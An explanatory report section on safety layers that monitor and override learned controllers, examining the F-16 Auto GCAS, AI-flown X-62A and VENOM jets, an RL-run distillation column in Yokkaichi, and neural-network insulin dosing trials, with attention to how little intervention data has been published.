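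The X-62A offers practical support. Its safety trips, which return control to a pilot, check more than 200 limits. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every flight with AI in control had counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an ordinary F-16, even though the AI was "completely unproven". But a trained pilot was ready to take over on those flights, and a forklift in a warehouse has nobody in that role.

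Approval may need evidence about the learned policy as well as the safety layer, because the layer protects only against the hazards its designers wrote down. Its design also assumes how often it will have to intervene, and only evidence about the policy can support that assumption. Each intervention also carries some risk, as when a forklift brakes hard with a raised load. European aviation guidance asks for evidence about the learning process, and AMLAS-RL offers a way to organize it.

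ASTM's standard defines a system's coverage as the conditions in which both a monitor and a recovery function work. This definition could settle much of the dispute over evidence. For hazards within the coverage, an assessor mainly needs to know how often, and in what situations, the policy will rely on the safety layer. For other hazards, the layer gives no protection, so the assessor needs the full evidence about the policy. If a reactor has a relief valve sized for its worst pressure rise, the assessor may need little evidence about how the policy handles pressure. A car in city traffic requires much more evidence, because no simple monitor covers everything the car could hit.

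However, the hazard list may be incomplete, so assessors can't be sure where the coverage ends. This is a good reason to test the policy widely even when the layer has a proof. Checking the monitor again would not have revealed the forklift's tipping hazard, but the engineers might have found it by watching the new policy take a few corners in a simulator that modelled the raised load.

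## What has happened where such layers were used?

Investigators have reconstructed the failures of Uber's test car, Cruise's robotaxi, the 737 MAX and the Therac-25 in great detail. Systems that work are less well documented, and most of the records come from the organizations that built or bought them. Even so, four cases have enough history to examine: the F-16's automatic ground-collision system, fighter jets flown by learned agents, a distillation column run by reinforcement learning, and neural networks that dose insulin. For each one, it matters how often the safety layer had to act, because a year without an accident may mean that the layer worked every time or that it was never needed.

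### A pull-up at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014. Its main controller is a human pilot, so its record is only indirect evidence about learned policies. Otherwise it follows the Simplex pattern, with a single manoeuvre as its backup policy. It exists because pilots who faint, become disoriented or concentrate too hard on a target sometimes fly undamaged jets into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force statistics that attribute 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

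The software predicts the jet's path from its position and performance and compares the path with stored terrain data. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, or five times the force of gravity. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, but can override it.

The designers ranked their aims: first do no harm, then stay out of the pilot's way, then prevent collisions. This order explains why the system waits until the last moment. Fighter pilots dive towards the ground on purpose, and they would soon turn off a system that interrupted them. A jet diving at 45 degrees and 275 metres per second loses about 545 metres of height in a 5g pull-up at constant speed, plus any height it loses while rolling. If the system acted two seconds earlier, it would interrupt dives that still had another 390 metres to spare, and many of those pilots would have been about to pull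 up anyway. Waiting this long works only if errors in the jet's position and the terrain data are small.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9g. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the turn became a dive, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The student's instructor, flying nearby, told him to recover three times, as the jet passed 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. An automatic cockpit voice called "altitude" just above 11,000 feet and "pull up" at around 8,000. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took over at about the time of the instructor's third call and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At its average rate of descent, the jet would have fallen that far in about three seconds. According to Lockheed Martin, the student regained consciousness during the recovery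 and pulled up harder.

Neither the warnings nor the instructor, who could see what was happening, could help the unconscious pilot. A safety layer that relied on a person to respond, as Uber's did, would not have saved the jet.

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Neither count is dated, but Lockheed Martin's account describes a 2020 installation as upcoming, so the current total may well be higher.

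The individual saves are convincing, since an F-16 in a steep dive with an unconscious pilot is unlikely to recover any other way, but they don't establish how reliable the system is. The laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these fatal crashes, but that figure can't come from counting saves. Even if the system had succeeded in twelve out of twelve emergencies, its true failure rate could be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Supporting the 98 per cent figure would take about 150 successes in a row. Neither organization's account gives the number of crashes the system failed to prevent, or the number of false recoveries, which the designers cared about even more.

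The system was also rescuing human pilots, who rarely need it. If 600 jets each flew 200 hours a year for five years, twelve saves would be one per 50,000 flight hours. A learned policy that needed a rescue every 50 hours would trigger the system a thousand times as often. It might also do so from stranger positions, for example after rolling the jet upside down just before the recovery starts, which an unconscious pilot does not do.

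### Learned agents in fighter jets

In late 2022, the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, put learned agents in control of the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that test pilots had used for decades to try out experimental flight controls. The Air Current reports that the jet's safety trips date from the late 1990s and that engineers left them unchanged when they installed new computers for machine learning.

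When the aircraft approaches one of its 200-odd limits, a trip disconnects the experimental controller and stabilizes the aircraft before the safety pilot takes over. Gray, the chief test pilot, finds the experience disconcerting because at first "things still look like they're going bad". The safety pilot has to wait a moment for the automatic recovery to take effect.

*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights, during which the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The changes averaged nearly 5,000 lines per flight, which would be very hard to justify without a separate layer around the software. Sha's group wanted to allow similarly rapid software changes in factories in the 1990s.

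In 2023 the agents flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, then flew nose-to-nose attacks in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 mph. If 1,200 mph was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds from collision. A pilot who needed a second to notice a bad turn and reach for a switch would have been too late, so safety then depended on the automatic limits and on how the team had planned the encounter.

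The X-62A's pilots could also disconnect the agent themselves, and Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. Automatic trips could still have ended the agent's control, because they work without any action by the pilot. Published accounts of the flights don't give the number of automatic trips.

The record shows only that a team flew a series of changing, unproven agents in a dangerous setting without losing the aircraft. Twenty-one flights without an accident are compatible with an accident rate of up to 13 per cent per flight. The stronger evidence comes from the safety trips' earlier use with other experimental controllers, and from any analysis the Air Force did of the 200 limits.

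The next aircraft are closer to ordinary F-16s. Under the VENOM programme, the Air Force fitted several jets with a kit that lets an agent control the flight surfaces and the throttle. Flights to check the modified aircraft began in June 2026, and an agent took control in July, according to the U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent. DARPA (2026) describes a switch that moves control between pilot and agent, and says the kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged. That helps the safety argument because existing evidence about the core software can still be used.

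Before the flights, engineers planned tests in an F-16 simulator to confirm that no command from the agent could push the aircraft outside its flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres it can safely fly. Samuel King explains in *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* that the tests also had to keep aggressive manoeuvres within what the pilot's body can stand.

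That second limit protects the pilot both as a person and as the agent's fallback. The Arizona student passed out in a turn of nearly 9g. An agent that made the same turn could knock out the pilot who was supposed to take over from it, which would be a common-cause failure.

DARPA and the Air Force have not said whether the VENOM jets carry the X-62A's safety trips, and their announcements don't include the number of flights, trips or pilot takeovers. The programme is also meant to prepare for aircraft with no one on board. Those aircraft will need a replacement for the last step of the X-62A's sequence, the transfer to a safety pilot. The records of the X-62A and the VENOM jets don't include one.

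### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The longest published run of a reinforcement-learning policy among these cases was on a much slower machine, a distillation column that ENEOS Materials, a synthetic rubber maker, uses to purify butadiene at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automatic control had not managed to replace the operators. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports the account that Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, gave at a conference run by Yokogawa, which supplied the AI and sponsored the coverage.

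The companies trained the policy in a simulator and checked it against past plant data. Operators then reviewed its recommendations for six months and typed in those they accepted. This went further than shadow mode because the accepted recommendations affected the plant. The policy controlled the valves directly only after those six months.

It ran the column from 17 January to 21 February 2022, a total of 840 hours. Several older protections stayed in place:

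- Fixed rules limited what the policy could do.
- The plant's ordinary control system kept its alarms and interlocks.
- That control system worked alongside separate emergency shut-off and fire protection equipment, according to Yokogawa (2022).
- Operators could stop the policy and go back to conventional operation, and the companies had planned in advance how to respond if the AI malfunctioned.

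These protections are not equally independent. Some of the interlocks run inside the control system that carries out the policy's commands, so an analyst using LOPA could not credit them against a failure of that system. The emergency shut-off equipment could earn separate credit if it had its own sensors and valves, but the companies' accounts don't include that detail.

Sakura reported no manual takeover and no off-specification product in the 35 days. Yokogawa had been slightly more guarded in its announcement, writing that "basically, no human intervention was required". If there were in fact no takeovers, the 3/*n* rule supports a rate of less than one per 280 hours, or about one every 12 days. This helps an operator decide whether the policy saves work, but it is far too weak a bound to establish safety in a plant full of flammable hydrocarbons.

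The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown. In March 2023 Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the policy after almost a year of testing, including winter and summer temperatures about 40°C apart. Steam use for the task was 40 per cent lower than under manual control. Engineers modified the plant during the shutdown, but the same policy stayed in use. Its operating hours are therefore stronger evidence than the same hours spread over a series of retrained policies, although the plant was not quite the same throughout.

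By 2026 the system had been in use for more than four years without problems related to the model, according to Sakura. That is about 35,000 hours before subtracting shutdowns. Taken at face value, it supports a rate of less than one such problem in about 16 months. However, the company decides what counts as a problem. Neither ENEOS Materials nor Yokogawa has published how often the fixed rules changed the policy's commands, how often an interlock acted, or how often operators switched the policy off after the first 35 days.

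Operators may also be becoming less able to take over from the policy. Under conventional operation, experienced operators adjusted this column's valves four times an hour. Yokogawa lists the end of that work among the safety benefits, since it reduces strain and human error, and ENEOS Materials gives the retirement of experienced staff as a reason for using AI. But after four years in which the policy has done the job, some operators on shift may never have done it themselves. The plant can still shut down safely without that skill, as long as the shutdown equipment works, but it would lose manual control as a gentler fallback that makes a shutdown unnecessary. Regular practice, in the plant or on the simulator, would be an inexpensive way to maintain the skill.

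### Networks that dose insulin

An automated insulin system reads a glucose sensor every few minutes and sets how much insulin a pump delivers. Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) write in *GlucOS* that too much insulin can kill within hours and too little within days. Insulin keeps working for up to three hours after injection, so an override has to come before the dose, and once glucose is low, the patient has to eat sugar.

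The first neural network that the University of Virginia tested for this job imitated the university's existing dosing algorithm, which used model predictive control. Every five minutes, that algorithm predicts how glucose would respond to various sequences of doses, picks the best sequence, and gives its first dose. This calculation takes more computing than a small wearable pump can easily supply. Castillo, Pryor and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control*, trained networks to reproduce the algorithm's answers with a short, fixed calculation.

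This makes the network a much easier case than a policy trained by reinforcement learning. There is no reward for it to exploit, and engineers can check any of its doses against the original algorithm's. Rare states are still a concern, because ordinary recordings contain thousands of quiet nights and few emergencies. A network trained on them may copy the algorithm well on average but badly in emergencies. Castillo and colleagues therefore thinned out near-duplicate examples and kept more of them where a small change in the patient's state changes the dose sharply. Accuracy improved fourfold. Two networks trained this way were the first to receive regulatory clearance for clinical tests in which a network doses insulin directly in people.

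In the first trial, 15 adults used the network for 18 hours and the original algorithm for another 18, in random order. The original algorithm already had approval for use in trials, according to the trial's protocol, *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)* (Kovatchev, Oliveri and Brown, 2023). The network had never dosed a person before, so the protocol added other protections. Participants stayed in a hotel under supervision and ate set meals. The trial excluded anyone who had had a seizure or lost consciousness from low glucose in the previous year, or had developed ketoacidosis, the acid build-up that follows a lack of insulin (ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*).

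According to the registry, the trial was too small to test formally whether the network was no worse than the algorithm. Fifteen people used it for 18 hours each, or 270 hours in total. Even with no dangerous events, that would only support a rate below one per 90 hours, and a rate near that limit would be unacceptable in a device worn all year. The trial's planned outcomes included malfunctions that needed the study team to step in, according to trials.co, but these summaries don't include the number that occurred.

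The network in the successor trial took up 11 kilobytes, down from about 3,500. Six adults completed a week with it at home and a week with their usual treatment. The table gives the averages from *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025).

| | Usual treatment | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Average glucose | 168 mg/dL | 161 mg/dL |
| Time in the target range, 70 to 180 mg/dL | 63.3% | 66.4% |
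| Time below 70 mg/dL | 0.9% | 1.6% |

There were no serious adverse events in 42 person-days, which is evidence that the rate is below one per person every two weeks. Time below range rose from about 13 minutes a day to 23, but it varied so much between people that six participants are too few to tell whether the network caused the increase.

The comparison with the original algorithm is more informative than these outcomes. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of trials, reports that 99 per cent of the small network's doses were within 0.0317 units of the algorithm's, and that the two never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. If one unit lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, an error of 0.0317 units changes it by less than 2 mg/dL. At one dose every five minutes, an hour of such errors in the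 same direction would change it by only about 19 mg/dL. The remaining 1 per cent of doses, about three a day, matters more, and the review doesn't give the largest difference.

Here too the protocol's safety limits relied heavily on people. Participants spent about a day and a half in a hotel, then went home under remote monitoring. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET (MiniNET)* required each of them to have a companion who knew what to do in an emergency and lived with them or within about 30 minutes. The companion was in effect part of the backup policy, because a pump can stop giving insulin but can't give sugar to someone who has passed out. The protocol from the University of Virginia (2024) records that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also had the university revise the rules for treating high and low glucose and for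 stopping the trial. In an earlier trial of the original algorithm, *Fully Automated Closed Loop Control in Adolescents with Type 1 Diabetes* (2020), the FDA's review added a rule to stop after a single case of ketoacidosis or severe low glucose attributable to the study.

A stopping rule of this kind limits how many people a bad controller can harm, but protecting the first one requires a check on each dose, which GlucOS adds. Every five minutes, a simple dosing formula and a learned model each propose a pump setting. The software adds up how far the learned model has departed from the formula over the past three hours. The learned model controls the pump while this total stays within a limit, and the software restricts its doses once the total exceeds it. Venugopalan and colleagues rely on the fact that all correct dosing methods give about the same total dose over a long enough period,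 so a learned model should differ mainly in timing. They formally verified the most critical code, including the 25 lines that calculate the simple dose.

The size of the limit is critical. If the limit were 1.5 units and one unit lowered a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, a badly timed 1.5 units could take them from a healthy 120 mg/dL to a dangerous 45. The design also assumes that the glucose sensor shared by both dosing methods works. If the sensor read high, both doses would be too large, and the difference between them might stay small.

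One person has used GlucOS to manage their diabetes for six months, and Venugopalan and colleagues describe this use as safe and effective. They also ran it on 21 simulated patients, including with a deliberately malicious learned model. The limits kept glucose control at recommended levels in attacks that would otherwise have killed the simulated patient. The simulations are better evidence about the safety layer because they forced it to act, but they covered only attacks the team had thought of.

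The University of Virginia has since moved from imitation to reinforcement learning. *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus Priming*, on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes a trial, listed as enrolling, of an added component trained this way. There is no original algorithm to compare its doses with, so the trial has no equivalent of the reassuring 99 per cent figure.

### Comparing the records

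| | Auto GCAS | X-62A and VENOM | Distillation column | Virginia insulin trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main controller | Human pilot | Learned agents | Policy trained by reinforcement learning | Network imitating an algorithm |
| Time to act | Seconds | About a second at the closest approach | Minutes for most level changes | Minutes to hours, but doses are irreversible |
| Safe state | Climbing with wings level | Stable flight with a pilot in control | Manual control, or shutdown | Insulin paused for a limited time, sugar if glucose is low |
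| Human role | None during the recovery, then flies on | Takes over after a trip, or by switch | Can stop the policy and run the column | Staff monitor, a companion helps in an emergency |
| Exposure | Hundreds of jets since 2014 | 21 X-62A flights, VENOM since June 2026 | More than four years | 15 people for 18 hours, six for a week |
| Interventions made public | 11 or 12 aircraft saved | No use of the pilot's switch in the dogfights; automatic trips not given | No takeover in 35 days; interlock trips not given | Not given in the trial summaries |

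The less time there is at the start of an emergency, the less a person can contribute. Auto GCAS completes the recovery without the pilot. The X-62A's trips steady the aircraft before the pilot takes over, so the pilot doesn't have to react within fractions of a second. At the Yokkaichi column, an operator can usually watch the level drift, decide what to do and step in, and the emergency equipment covers anything faster. Harm from insulin also takes a while to develop, but the person who has to respond may be unable to use that time because they are asleep or already confused by low glucose.

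Learned controllers have also been used less where the task is harder. The policy with by far the most hours runs the slowest process and has a shutdown system as backup. The agents in the most demanding setting have 21 published flights, all with a trained pilot on board. Auto GCAS has been used for a long time and in real emergencies, but people caused those emergencies. None of these records includes a published count of how often an automatic layer stopped a learned controller from causing a disaster in regular service.

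Any modern control system can easily log such counts, and they would change how the records should be interpreted. Suppose the shutdown equipment at Yokkaichi had not acted once in four years. That would reflect well on the policy, but the only evidence that the shutdown equipment works would be its proof tests. If it had acted 40 times and worked every time, engineers could say with 95 per cent confidence that it fails on fewer than about 7 per cent of such demands. They would also know that the policy was triggering the equipment about ten times a year, often enough to move it out of the low-demand category for which its proof tests were probably planned.
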